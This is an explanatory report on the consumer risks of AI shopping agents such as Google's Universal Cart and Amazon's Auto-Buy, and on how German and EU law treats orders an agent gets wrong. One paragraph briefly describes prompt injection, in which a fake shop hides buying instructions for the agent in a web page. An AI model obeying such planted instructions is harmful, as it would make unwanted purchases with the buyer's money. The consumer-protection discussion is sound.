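# Consumer risks of AI shopping agents after Google's I/O 2026 checkout announcement

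## What did the German guidance of May 2026 warn about, and what can shopping agents now do?

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, compares them and can also order and pay within limits the buyer sets. The industry uses the term "agentic commerce" for buying and selling in which such agents carry out some or all of the steps. Google and Amazon both announced new shopping agents in May 2026, and around 25 May the German news agency dpa responded with a short piece of consumer guidance. dpa took its list of risks and its advice from c't, a German computer magazine. Outlets abroad published the same English text, for instance in The Star's *'Agentic commerce'* in Malaysia and ArcaMax's *'Agentic commerce'* in the United States.

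### The risks and the advice

dpa began with the question of whether software may legally buy things for people at all. Probably yes, in many countries, was the answer, although legal experts see open questions about liability, contract law, consumer protection and payments. The agency then set out three areas of risk.

Liability is the first risk listed, and dpa left open who bears the loss if an agent orders the wrong product or buys from a fraudulent shop. According to *Google I/O 2026*, heise online's report on Google's announcement, agents and shops still lack common protocols and uniform definitions of the terms they exchange, so an agent may misread an offer and buy something the buyer didn't want.

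Shopping agents can also be manipulated. An agent needs permissions to be useful, and dpa named access to email, payment systems, calendars and online storage. If those permissions are too broad, an attacker who gains control of the agent can do a lot of damage with unwanted purchases. The attacker may not need control, because a fake shop can hide buying instructions for the agent in a web page it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Germany's federal office for IT security, the BSI, has said in its podcast that errors can also lead to wrong bookings, unwanted changes and needless costs, without any attacker.

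The last area is data protection. An agent works better the more it knows about a buyer's preferences, circumstances and past purchases. dpa considered this hard to reconcile with the principles of data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose requires), purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose it was collected for) and transparency in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency added that retailers could build psychological profiles from the data and use them to charge buyers different prices.

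The advice from c't fits in three lines:

- Always confirm purchases manually.
- Never give an agent full access to a bank account.
- Set spending limits.

dpa cited no case of a buyer who had actually lost money, so the piece is a forecast of trouble and not a record of it. The rules also fit together less neatly than they first appear to. A buyer who confirms every purchase by hand has switched off the one function that separates a buying agent from a well-informed search engine. A spending limit, on the other hand, does most of its work where the buyer has allowed the agent to pay without asking. Which rule matters therefore depends on what a given product can do, and the products differ a good deal.

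### From advice to purchase

The word "agent" is used for several kinds of software. *Agentic Commerce*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, includes digital shopping assistants that compare prices or suggest products for consumers, as well as software that helps retailers manage their range or negotiate delivery terms. *AI shopping agents*, from the law firm CMS, acknowledges that there is no settled definition, but separates agents that only assist the shopper from those that also execute the transaction. *Digital commerce redefined*, from the law firm Linklaters, describes three levels of increasing autonomy.

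For a consumer, three levels are enough to sort the products now on offer:

1. **The agent advises.** It answers questions, compares products and shows how a price has moved. The buyer orders in the usual way.
2. **The agent prepares a purchase for approval.** It fills a cart, or stands ready to complete the order form, and the buyer approves each purchase.
3. **The agent buys when conditions are met.** The buyer names the product and the price in advance, and the agent orders and pays without asking again.

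The BSI illustrates all of them with a trip to Italy. An agent can compare flights, check hotels and match dates. With the user's permission, it can also prepare or trigger bookings. The difference between preparing and triggering a booking is large for the buyer, even though it may be a small technical step once the agent has found the flight and filled in the form. A person who approves an order can check the product, price and seller one last time and catch earlier errors. A conditional purchase removes that check, so the buyer has to rely on the conditions. A condition such as "headphones under 100 euros" doesn't cover whether the shop looks suspicious.

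Retailers have long handled "customer not present" transactions, such as telephone orders. Pinsent Masons, in *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, argues that an order from an agent inside a chat window goes beyond what that category was meant to cover.

Sorted in this way, the main features from Google and Amazon look as follows.

| Feature | What the buyer does | Level | Availability |
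|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: comparisons, price history, shopping guides | Reads, then orders | Advises | US |
| Google: Universal Cart | Checks out with Google Pay or on the merchant's site | Prepares | US, since 15 October 2026 |
| Amazon: Scheduled Actions | Reviews the cart and checks out | Prepares | US |
| Amazon: Buy for Me | Taps a button for each purchase on another shop's site | Prepares | US |
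| Amazon: Auto-Buy | Sets a target price in advance | Buys on conditions | US |
| Google: agent purchases in Gemini Spark | Sets products, brands and a maximum amount in advance | Buys on conditions | Announced in May 2026, launch unclear |

### Google's cart and Google's buying agent

Google had been moving toward agent purchases for a year before the announcement that prompted dpa's coverage. In May 2025 it presented a "buy for me" button. Exciting Commerce's *Auch Google präsentiert „Buy for me“ für den AI-Commerce* (2025) quotes Google's description. The buyer taps "track price" on a product listing, chooses size and colour, and enters the amount they want to spend. Google notifies them when the price drops. If the buyer confirms the details and taps the button, Google puts the item in the cart on the merchant's site and completes the checkout with Google Pay. A person therefore still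 approved each purchase in this "agentic checkout" at the time it was made. Google planned the feature for the United States only.

On 19 May 2026, at its I/O developer conference, Google presented Universal Cart, a single shopping cart for products from several merchants. Users were to fill it from Google Search, the AI assistant Gemini, YouTube and Gmail. According to heise online, the cart draws on a Google directory of more than 60 billion product listings. It tracks prices, reports when a sold-out item is back in stock and takes account of loyalty points and card benefits. Google also promised that the cart would check for mistakes, for example by warning a buyer who is assembling a PC with parts from different retailers if two of them are incompatible.

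The cart and the merchants exchange product, cart and checkout data through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google released in January 2026. Google developed it with retail partners, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe were to help shape it through a technical council. A buyer can pay with Google Pay or finish the purchase on the merchant's own site. Either way, the merchant, not Google, is the "merchant of record", the legal seller responsible for delivery, returns and refunds.

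Google had promised Universal Cart for the summer, but the launch came later and offered less than planned. Ganapathy (2026), in *An intelligent new shopping cart*, announced it on 15 October for Search and the Gemini app in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, compared that post with the promises from May and found four functions. The cart keeps saved products across Search and Gemini, watches prices and stock, suggests a payment card and promotional codes, and passes the buyer on to checkout. YouTube, Gmail and the compatibility checks were missing. None of the four functions lets the agent buy anything itself, so users still decide on each purchase and pay for it, much as in any online shop.

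Google presented two separate projects at I/O 2026, but a reader of the dpa guidance would take them for one product, a cart that pays by itself. dpa told its readers that Google had announced an AI agent that can collect products from several platforms in one basket and also make payments on the user's behalf. The cart uses UCP and waits for the buyer. Fully automated purchases use a different standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which relies on signed records of what the buyer has allowed. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AP2 dates from September 2025 and started with more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard.

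Under AP2, the buyer states in advance which brands and products the agent may buy and how much it may spend. Google has said the agent will buy only if every condition is met. The protocol also creates a permanent digital receipt, so the buyer and merchant can consult the same data if the buyer returns the goods. Google intended to introduce the first of these functions in Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent that works on tasks in the background.

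As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Gemini Spark makes purchases for any users yet, since the October launch covered only the cart. Purchasing by Spark is the part of Google's plans that best fits the dpa warnings, and its status is the least certain. Universal Cart users already have to follow the advice to confirm purchases manually.

### Amazon's automatic purchases

On 13 May 2026, Amazon replaced its shopping assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, an Amazon vice president told Axios (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*). The new assistant works in Amazon's app, on its website and on Echo Show devices, and doesn't require a Prime membership or an Echo.

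Much of what Amazon's assistant does is give advice. Customers can type questions into the main search bar, compare products side by side and look up a year of price history. They can also use Scheduled Actions to set up recurring tasks, such as restocking pet food. In Amazon's example, a customer asks for a sunscreen to be added to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the last purchase was more than two months ago. The customer still has to review the cart and check out.

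Auto-Buy places an order when the same kind of condition is met. A customer can ask for headphones "when they're 30% off" or a T-shirt at $15 or less. According to Amazon's feature guide, updated on 29 October 2026, Alexa for Shopping checks prices regularly and then either alerts the customer or completes the purchase with the default payment method. US customers can use Auto-Buy now.

Auto-Buy predates the Alexa name. Amazon added it to Rufus shortly before Black Friday 2025, and Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* gives the most detailed account of how it worked at the time. The shopper opened a product page, started the Rufus chat and typed a request with a price or a discount. The shopper then had to confirm the price details and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". The software checked the price every 30 minutes and bought the product once it reached the target, even if the shopper was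 not logged in. Modern Retail found in the fine print that users had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Only Prime members in the United States could use Auto-Buy.

Both safeguards have gaps. Shoppers use the box to consent to a purchase that may happen months later, if at all. Modern Retail described a shopper who put garden tools on watch, forgot about them and no longer wanted them when the price fell. That shopper could use the cancellation window only if they noticed the order within a day. Will Haire, whose agency BellaVix works with online merchants, told Modern Retail that the feature "feels a bit like handing the casino your credit card", though he also thought an easier checkout would benefit Amazon and its sellers.

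It is uncertain whether both safeguards still apply. Amazon describes the automatic purchase in only two sentences of its October guide and mentions neither the box nor the 24 hours. The guide is a marketing page rather than a contract, and the safeguards may well remain under the new name. Even so, customers would be wise to check for the cancellation period before relying on it.

Buy for Me is harder to classify, but it belongs with the features that prepare a purchase for approval, even though software does nearly all of the work. It lets customers use Amazon's app to buy products from other shops when Amazon does not sell them itself. Amazon wrote in May that the feature "handles the entire purchase on your behalf", using the customer's primary address and credit card, which sounds like the highest degree of autonomy. According to Modern Retail, however, the shopper has to approve and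 execute the purchase. Amazon's October guide is consistent with this: the customer taps a "Buy For Me" button for each product, and the agent fills in the forms at the other shop. Unlike with Auto-Buy on Amazon's own site, the customer deals with Amazon while the goods come from a business they may never have heard of.

By October 2026 the assistant could also handle more than 100 everyday actions in a customer's account, including changes to Subscribe & Save, Amazon's programme of repeat deliveries. If it misunderstands a sentence, it could alter a standing order, the sort of unwanted change the BSI had in mind.

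### What buyers in Germany can use

Neither Universal Cart nor Alexa for Shopping is available in Germany. Amazon offers its assistant to US customers. Google plans to extend the UCP checkout to Canada and Australia next, and then to the United Kingdom. Constantin connects the EU's absence from these plans with the European Commission's competition fine against Google in July 2026. In May, dpa reported that the first trials of fully autonomous AI shopping, including payment, were running only in the United States.

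The industry had expected Europe to move sooner. In December 2025 Pascal Beij, chief commercial officer of the payment company Unzer, predicted the first European pilot for 2026 in Bluewin's *Shopping assistant AI is expected to go shopping itself from 2026* (2025). A pilot is not a general release, though, and the two agents that dpa named are not yet available in Europe. The guidance therefore warned German readers mostly about things they could not yet do. Advice about spending limits is more useful before the first purchase than after it, but for now practical experience with these products has to come from American buyers.

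People in Germany can, however, get shopping advice from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Deutschland hinkt beim Einkaufen mit KI deutlich hinterher* (Rothenberg, 2026), a dpa report of 25 November 2026, covers how many of them do so, and the version on the news site news.de, *Digitale Einkaufshelfer* (Knauth, 2026), contains the figures. The market research company NIQ surveyed more than 21,000 adults in 31 countries between 29 June and 13 July 2026, with samples meant to represent the population. In Germany, 13% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT in the previous three months to research products or help with a purchase decision, compared with 27% worldwide, 21% in Spain and 18% in Great Britain.

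The German sample was small, at 606 people. If it behaved like a simple random sample, chance could shift the 13% by almost three percentage points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gap with the worldwide figure, but it makes the gap with Britain less certain. In the same survey, 33% of German respondents said they use AI at least sometimes for purchase decisions, also below the 55% worldwide.

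Mathias Friedrichs of NIQ attributed the difference to caution. He told dpa that German consumers weigh purchases more carefully, worry about data protection, and place more trust in customer reviews, brands and expert recommendations. He saw no general hostility to AI, but suggested that Western Europe's relatively high average age may play a part. Friends and family remain far more influential than any chatbot, and 64% of the German respondents are guided by their recommendations.

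Other surveys report higher numbers. Graf's *Mehr als jeder Vierte nutzt KI beim Onlinekauf* cites a representative German survey in which more than one person in four uses AI when buying online. Deloitte's *Jeder Zweite in Europa shoppt mit KI-Unterstützung* puts the share across Europe at 56%, with price comparison the most common use at 32%. Differences in wording probably explain part of the spread. NIQ asked about research and decisions during three particular months, so a person who glances at an AI-generated price comparison might answer no to NIQ and yes to Deloitte. The NIQ figure is more useful for Germany because its period, sample size and question are known, but it is better read as a low estimate.

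The share of people aged 16 to 74 in Germany who use generative AI rose from 32% to 42% in a year, according to Retail-News' *Nutzung generativer KI steigt in Deutschland um zehn Prozentpunkte* (2026). Together with the NIQ result, this suggests that most Germans who use generative AI had not recently shopped with it. That may change at Christmas. In Bitkom's *Jede und jeder Vierte würde die Weihnachtsgeschenke einer KI überlassen* (2026), more than a third use AI for gift ideas and a quarter would leave the presents to an AI, although 69% trust their own ideas more. Retailers are preparing for agents that buy, and 57% of respondents in an industry study expect purchases by AI agents, according to Retail-News' *EHI-Studie zum Onlinehandel* (2026).

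The usage figures count people who ask AI for advice, not purchases made by an agent. The closest evidence on how far consumers would go comes from a survey by the EHI Retail Institute for the consultancy KPMG, reported in medianet's *KI hilft beim Kauf, doch der Kunde lenkt* (2026). When buying a smartphone, 72% of respondents would let an agent look for information and 45% would let it handle the payment. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor their country. Because 46% of respondents said they had often or very often used AI for purchase decisions in the past year, they were probably keener on the technology than the Germans in the NIQ sample. Their stated willingness is also weak evidence of what they would do, since hardly anyone has had the chance to act on it. Even in this group, 79% want to be able to take over the decision at any time, and 72% think it important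 to set rules, budgets and exclusions for the agent.

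## Is the buyer bound when an agent orders the wrong thing?

dpa left open who bears the loss when an agent orders the wrong product. For purchases in Germany, contract law and consumer law supply most of the answer, and one example is enough to work through it. A buyer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of black running shoes in size 42 for at most €120. The agent then makes one of three mistakes:

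- Case A: it orders size 43 for €119.
- Case B: it orders two pairs for €238.
- Case C: it pays €119 to a fake shop.

In cases A and B, a real shop receives an order that the buyer never wanted to place, and the order probably still binds the buyer. But the buyer can nearly always return the shoes within 14 days without proving that the agent made a mistake. Orders for hotel rooms, restaurant meals and flights are harder to undo, because the law gives no such right for them.

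Case C raises few questions of contract law. The buyer can rescind the contract for fraud under section 123 of the German Civil Code (BGB) or withdraw from it as a consumer, but neither right brings money back from a seller who has vanished. The buyer's best hope is a refund from the bank, and whether the bank owes one depends on payment law.

### Why the order counts as the buyer's own

Under German law, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, including online. A shop's product page normally only invites offers. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and the shop accepts by stating without reservation that it will carry out the order, or by sending the goods. A shopping agent has no legal personality, so it can't own the goods or owe the price. The buyer is therefore the customer, provided the agent's order counts as the buyer's declaration.

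Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dealt with a related question in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012, X ZR 37/12). A man booked flights from Dresden to Larnaca for two people on an airline's website. He didn't yet know who would travel with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" (not yet known) into the second passenger's name fields, although the form warned that names could not be changed later. The airline's system accepted the entry, sent a confirmation and collected €365.42 for both tickets. When he phoned to supply the name, the airline refused to add it, and he flew alone.

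The BGH awarded him €182.71 for the second ticket because no contract for it had been formed. The court held that the person or business using a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system itself. A court must therefore read an order as a human recipient could understand it in good faith, not as the software would probably process it.

In the shoe example, this approach favours the shop, which receives an ordinary-looking order for one pair in size 43 or for two pairs. Once it accepts, the buyer owes €119 or €238. The shop never saw the buyer's instruction to the agent, so the instruction can't change the meaning of the order. The outcome could be different if the shop received the buyer's limits with the order, as some payment systems for agents might allow. If the shop could read "one pair, size 42", it would struggle to argue that it thought the customer wanted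 two.

The judgment does not fit shopping agents perfectly, because it concerned a seller's booking system and the customer had typed the order himself. A shopping agent works on the buyer's side and also chooses the product and the shop. German lawyers nevertheless start from the same rule. The law firm Härting regards AI as a kind of tool and attributes its statements to the user, but leaves open whether the user makes the declaration when setting up the agent or only at a later human step. In a chapter of the essay collection *AI-Contracting* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2026), Sebastian Schwamberger attributes the statements to the operator after ruling out the AI, which has no legal personality, and the developer, who is too far removed. Reasonable expectations limit this attribution.

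### Could the rules on human agents apply instead?

The buyer would do better under the rules for human agents. Under section 164 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB)*, an agent's declaration takes effect directly for and against the principal if the agent makes it in the principal's name and within the authority the principal has given. If the agent exceeds that authority, the contract binds the principal only if the principal approves it (section 177). If the principal rejects it, the other party can demand performance or damages from the agent under section 179. If the agent didn't know that they lacked authority, the other party can recover only the losses from relying on the contract.

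If these rules applied by analogy, the buyer could reject both orders. The agent had authority to buy one pair in size 42, so it exceeded that authority when it ordered size 43 and when it ordered two pairs. The law releases the principal in such cases partly because a human agent can be made to pay under section 179. The main reason to doubt the analogy is that software owns nothing, so the shop would have no one to claim against and would bear the risk of a program that the buyer chose and the shop has never examined.

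Even if a court accepted that argument, the buyer might still be bound. German law separates an agent's authority toward outsiders from the internal instructions on how to use it. A human agent who breaks only an internal instruction still binds the principal. *BGB AT 2*, a textbook for law students (Lüdde 2025), gives an exception for cases where the other party knows of the breach or could easily have recognised it. A court would therefore have to decide whether "one pair, size 42, at most €120" limits the agent's authority or is only an internal instruction. If the buyer gave it as a single errand, it looks like the full extent of the agent's authority. A standing permission to restock the household within a monthly budget looks more like general authority with internal instructions, and then the shop could rely on the order.

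Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, treats AI agents as hybrids between people and tools, distinguishes grades of autonomy and applies section 278 BGB by analogy. Under that section, debtors answer for the fault of the people they use to perform their obligations. The analogy helps decide who pays when an AI system performs a contract badly, but not whether a contract exists.

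A buyer should therefore assume that the agent's order binds them and look for a way to undo it.

### Rescission for error

German law lets people rescind a declaration they made by mistake. Section 119 BGB covers anyone who misunderstood what their declaration meant, and anyone who made one they did not intend, for example by typing 43 instead of 42. Section 120 extends this to declarations that a messenger or technical facility transmits incorrectly. The buyer must rescind without undue delay after discovering the error, and the contract then counts as void from the start.

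Courts have already applied these rules to software. In a case that Ackermann (2013) discusses, a seller entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop, but a data transfer fault changed it to €245 on the website. The BGH treated this the same as a seller mistyping the price. It let the seller rescind because the error on the web page still had an effect when the seller later accepted the customer's order. Ackermann finds that reasoning strangely vague, because the test under section 119 is whether the person was in error at the moment of the declaration.

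Under German law, an error about the reasons for a purchase usually does not release the buyer from the contract. If a man orders size 43 because he wrongly believes the brand runs small, he has still said what he meant to say. His mistake was in deciding what to order, and he bears that risk.

It therefore matters how the agent arrived at size 43. If it selected size 42 and a faulty conversion table changed this to 43 on the way to the shop, the situation resembles the laptop case, and section 120 fits well. If the agent chose 43 because it concluded from customer reviews that the shoe runs small, nothing went wrong in transmission. The buyer can argue that they wanted to declare "42" and that the order said "43". The shop can answer that the buyer left the choice to software and is merely disappointed with the result.

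The order for two pairs could likewise be a technical error, if the agent submitted the form twice because the first page timed out, or a misjudgment of what the buyer wanted, if it reasoned that each pair, at €119, was below the €120 limit.

Härting's lawyers think the user can probably rescind for a technical error in transmission, but not merely because they "did not want to make the declaration made in this way". If the AI makes a mistake, the user is generally bound by it. The lawyers consider cancellation conceivable, however, when the AI makes a declaration outside the scope the user specified. On that view, the shoe buyer has a decent case because the instructions named both the size and the number of pairs. A buyer who had asked only for "good running shoes for about €120" would have hardly any case.

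The test would be different under the rules on human agents, because section 166 BGB considers the agent's errors and generally not the principal's. An agent that meant to order size 43 made no error in its declaration. A buyer who relied on the agency analogy but lost on the question of authority could therefore lose the right to rescind too. Thomas Rüfner's chapter in *AI-Contracting* discusses a similar problem, an order placed by a refrigerator, and also treats the attribution of the order separately from the relevance of the error.

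A buyer who rescinds must also compensate the shop under section 122 for what it lost by relying on the order, though never for more than a valid contract would have been worth to it. If the shop has spent €6 on packing and postage, the buyer owes €6, but not the profit the shop hoped to make on the shoes. The buyer owes nothing if the shop knew of the error or should have known.

The buyer also has to prove the error, which requires a record of the instruction and of what the agent did with it. Buyers cannot use rescission to escape a purchase they have come to regret. According to the prevailing view among German scholars, the shop may hold the buyer to the order they meant to place, so if the shop offers to send size 42 for €119, or to deliver only one pair, the buyer has to accept.

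### The order button and the page nobody reads

None of this matters unless the shop has concluded a valid contract with a consumer. For online purchases, section 312j BGB requires the shop to show the main features of the product, the total price and certain other information, clearly and prominently, immediately before the order. The shop must also design the checkout so that the consumer expressly confirms the obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by clicking a button, the button must carry the words "zahlungspflichtig bestellen" (order with obligation to pay) or an equally clear phrase, and nothing else. No contract is formed unless the shop obtains this confirmation in the required form.

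The button rule implements Article 8(2) of the European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, and people still litigate over it. In LG Karlsruhe (2026), an association complained to the regional court in Karlsruhe that an order page did not list the product's main features and that its button did not make the obligation to pay clear. The association sued under unfair competition law, so it did not need to identify a customer who had misread the page.

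How the rule applies to an agent depends on how the order is placed. With a cart like Google's, a person approves each purchase. If such a cart came to Germany, that person could read the button, and the rule would work as intended.

An agent may also visit an ordinary shop and click the usual order button. The shop has then displayed everything it had to display and may not know that software clicked. If the click counts as the buyer's, the confirmation should too, and the contract stands.

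Conditional purchases are the main difficulty. The buyer sets a price in October, the agent sends the order through a data interface in December, and no page with a button appears. Section 312j requires the information immediately before the order, and in October the buyer did not yet know the shop or the final price. One can still argue that the buyer confirmed the obligation to pay in October, but a ruling from January 2019 supports the strict reading. The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) held that Amazon's Dash Button, a small device for reordering household goods, broke both requirements because customers pressed it without seeing the current price and it did not carry the necessary words. If courts treat conditional purchases the same way, the shoe buyer owes nothing, whatever the reason for the agent's mistake.

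A newer decision from the same court supports the opposite view. In OLG München's *Online-Fahrzeugkauf* (2026), a consumer who had ordered a car online sought a refund, arguing partly that the seller had not met the requirements for electronic consumer contracts. The court held that section 312j does not apply to someone who visits an online shop intending to buy. Shops could argue that a person who tells software to buy shoes also intends to pay.

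That argument has two weaknesses. First, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a dispute over a hotel booking (*Fuhrmann-2*, C-249/21), that whether the button is clear enough depends only on its wording, which leaves little room to consider what the customer intended. Second, the shoe buyer intended to pay for one pair in size 42, not for the order the agent placed.

### Does consumer law need a human buyer?

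Some scholars see the button as one symptom of a larger problem. They argue that EU consumer law presumes a person makes the purchase decision, and that it concentrates protection around the moment the contract is formed. Shops must inform buyers at that point because buyers can read the information, and must not mislead them because misled buyers choose badly. Courts judge a sales practice by its effect on an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and attentive.

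A person using a shopping agent decides earlier, when they choose the software and set its limits, so there may be nobody to inform when the contract is made. An agent can read a hundred pages of terms, but text hidden from humans may deceive it. Protection would therefore have to start sooner, with rules on how companies build agents. Christoph Busch takes this approach in *AI-Contracting*, proposing to rethink consumer protection "from buttons to APIs" (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and asking whether AI agents need their own average-consumer test.

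The most detailed answer comes from the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European legislation. Its 2023 *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* finds that existing consumer law can handle agents with fairly small changes. According to the report, an agent's acts count as the consumer's, and a contract made through an agent remains a consumer contract with all the usual protection. Shops must still provide the required information, even if the consumer never looks at it.

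The EU's Court of Justice has held that people do not lose their status as consumers by being knowledgeable, and the institute argues that they should not lose it by using clever software either. It also argues that shops serve customers with and without agents, so their duties can hardly depend on whether a customer uses one. To the objection that nobody makes an informed decision any more, the institute answers that the consumer makes one by consciously choosing to act through the agent.

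This last answer is less convincing than the other two. A buyer who chooses an agent in May has at best made an informed decision about the agent, not about a pair of shoes it finds in December. The institute seems to have seen this gap, because it accepts attribution only if consumers can set and review the agent's criteria, switch it off, and stop a purchase before it becomes binding. An app might announce the order for size 43 and give the buyer a short time to object. The institute preferred this to a special cancellation period afterwards, which would mostly duplicate the existing right of withdrawal.

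In 2023 the European Law Institute still attributed even an assistant's completely unexpected decisions to the consumer, subject to national rules on mistake, and left the consumer to seek compensation from the provider. Its model rules for digital assistants, presented in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), shift part of the risk to the shop by limiting attribution when an assistant departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Under Article 22, the buyer of the size 43 shoes would have a good argument for owing nothing.

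Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked at the webinar whether this is fair to traders, who can't foresee what another person's software will do either. She also doubted that the institute really treats assistants as tools, since parts of its rules resemble agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission worried that some of the obligations might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

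The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), differs in that the other party loses the right to rely on an unexpected action only if it knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. Under it, a shop that receives a normal-looking order for size 43 could hold the buyer to the contract. Neither set of rules is German law, so the shoe buyer can't invoke either in court.

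### Sending the shoes back

For most goods, the buyer can ignore nearly all of these questions, because consumers can withdraw from a distance purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason (sections 312g and 355 BGB). This right applies whether the agent misread a table, misjudged a review or did exactly what the buyer asked.

In case A, the buyer tells the shop they are withdrawing and posts the shoes within another 14 days. The shop must refund the €119 and the cost of standard delivery, but it can wait until the shoes arrive or the buyer proves they have been sent. If the agent chose express delivery, the buyer doesn't get the surcharge back.

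The buyer pays the return postage if the shop told them so beforehand. Otherwise the shop pays, and many shops pay voluntarily. The buyer may try the shoes on at home, but may owe compensation for lost value after running in them outside. If the buyer notices the agent's mistake in time, it therefore costs them at most the return postage.

In case B the buyer may want to keep one pair. The online withdrawal rules expressly allow this, since they refer to the contract "or the part of the contract" that the consumer wants to cancel.

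Those rules are new. They come from the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Verbrauchervertrags- und des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* (2026), the official text of an amending act, and according to Bitkom's *Praxisleitfaden zur Umsetzung des Widerrufsbuttons* (2026) the requirement took effect on 19 June 2026. A trader that sells through a website or app must now offer an electronic withdrawal function there. It works in two steps:

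1. The consumer selects "Vertrag widerrufen" (withdraw from contract), or a phrase that means the same, and enters or confirms their name, the contract and an electronic address for the receipt.
2. The consumer selects "Widerruf bestätigen" (confirm withdrawal). The trader must then send a receipt without delay, with the content of the declaration and the date and time it arrived.

The function must remain easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. A declaration is on time if the consumer sends it before the period ends. With the function, a consumer whose agent has ordered from an unfamiliar shop does not have to search for the right email address and has proof of the date they sent the declaration.

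It is less clear where the buyer will find the withdrawal function if the agent bought through another company's platform. The trader must provide the function on the interface where the consumer concluded the contract, but when a platform only arranges the sale, another company controls that interface. Bitkom covers this situation in a chapter of its guide, including the transfer of customers from an intermediary's portal to the trader's website. The European Law Institute also wanted agents to be able to use the function themselves, but the new section 356a BGB does not require this.

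The 14 days begin only after the trader has informed the consumer about the right of withdrawal, including where to find the new function. If shoes arrive on 7 December 2026 and the trader has properly given this information, the buyer has until 21 December to withdraw. Otherwise, the right lasts until 21 December 2027, because the law adds at most 12 months. It therefore matters whether a notice that only the agent has read counts as informing the consumer. The institute would count information that an agent finds by itself as received by the consumer only if the consumer can see it too, for instance in a log. A shop can avoid the dispute by emailing the notice to the buyer.

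An agent that searches worldwide can also order from a shop outside this system. Swiss law, for example, has no statutory right of withdrawal for distance purchases, according to CMS's *Die Bedeutung des deutschen Widerrufsrechts für Schweizer Unternehmen insbesondere im E-Commerce*. A Swiss shop that directs its business at German consumers can't contract out of the German protection, but a shop that doesn't target them may be able to rely on Swiss law. The buyer may not realize that the agent has ordered from such a shop.

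### Purchases the buyer can't send back

The right of withdrawal has exceptions, and some of them cover purchases people are likely to give an agent. Google has said it wants to extend its checkout to hotels and food delivery, where the right mostly doesn't apply.

| What the agent buys | Right of withdrawal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes from stock | Yes | Ordinary distance purchase |
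| Running shoes with the buyer's name stitched on | No | Made to the customer's specification |
| Hotel room for a fixed date | No | Exception for accommodation on specific dates |
| Restaurant meal for delivery | No | Perishable food |
| Flight or train ticket | No | Separate exclusion for passenger transport |
| Shoes from a commercial seller in an online-only auction | Yes | The exception covers only auctions that people can attend in person |
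| Shoes from a private seller | No | The seller is not a trader |

Almost everything in the BSI's example of a trip to Italy, with flights and a hotel, falls under the table's exceptions to the right to cancel. These exceptions make sense, because a hotel holds a room for one guest and may be unable to sell it again at short notice, and a restaurant can't resell a pizza. Parliament and the EU wrote them for people who change their minds, but they apply equally to people whose software made a mistake.

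This leaves the buyer with rescission, which may require compensating the seller. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable room at €140 for 13 June instead of 13 July. If a technical fault changed the date, the buyer can rescind. But if the hotel has meanwhile turned away another guest for 13 June, it can claim the lost €140 under section 122. The buyer will probably pay little or nothing if they notice the error within an hour, but may pay for the whole night if they notice it in mid-June. With a food order, the buyer has only minutes to catch the error, because the restaurant starts cooking as soon as the order arrives.

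The order-button rule still applies to hotel bookings and flights. *Fuhrmann-2* began with a customer who booked hotel rooms through Booking.com, did not turn up and disputed the bill because the button said only "Buchung abschließen" (complete booking). The EU court left it to the German judges to decide whether those words reveal an obligation to pay. If an agent makes the wrong hotel booking, a defective checkout may therefore help the buyer more than a proven mistake, because without a contract the buyer doesn't owe section 122 compensation either.

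### The comparison with the United States

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Linklaters notes that no federal law specifically addresses AI agents.

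The 1999 act also has a rule on mistakes that individuals make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shop's automated checkout. The individual can avoid the result if the system offered no chance to correct the error and they react promptly. The rule offers little help when a shopper's own agent makes the mistake, such as by picking size 43.

Lauren Henry Scholz argues for a more protective approach in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2016). She contends that an algorithm, unlike a human agent, can't consent to anything beyond the objectives its user has made known. She would presume that contracts made by opaque "black box" algorithms fall outside contract law, though she accepts that some may be enforceable. On her reasoning, the buyer in case A agreed only to size 42.

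The larger difference appears after delivery, because the United States has no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. The federal cooling-off rule covers door-to-door sales and similar situations. An American buyer who receives the wrong shoes usually depends on the shop's returns policy, which is normally part of the shop's terms. *Agentic AI Commerce* (National Law Review, 2026) lists as an open question whether a website's terms bind a user who never saw them because an agent did the shopping.

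## Can the buyer recover the loss from the company behind the agent?

A buyer who can't escape the contract or return the purchase may still have a claim against the provider, the company that runs the agent. The claim has a solid basis in German law if the agent ignored a clear instruction, and the provider can't exclude it completely in its standard terms. The claim is much weaker if the instruction was vague or a fraudster deceived the agent. Buyers have to rely on general contract law and on rules for digital products that lawmakers wrote without shopping agents in mind.

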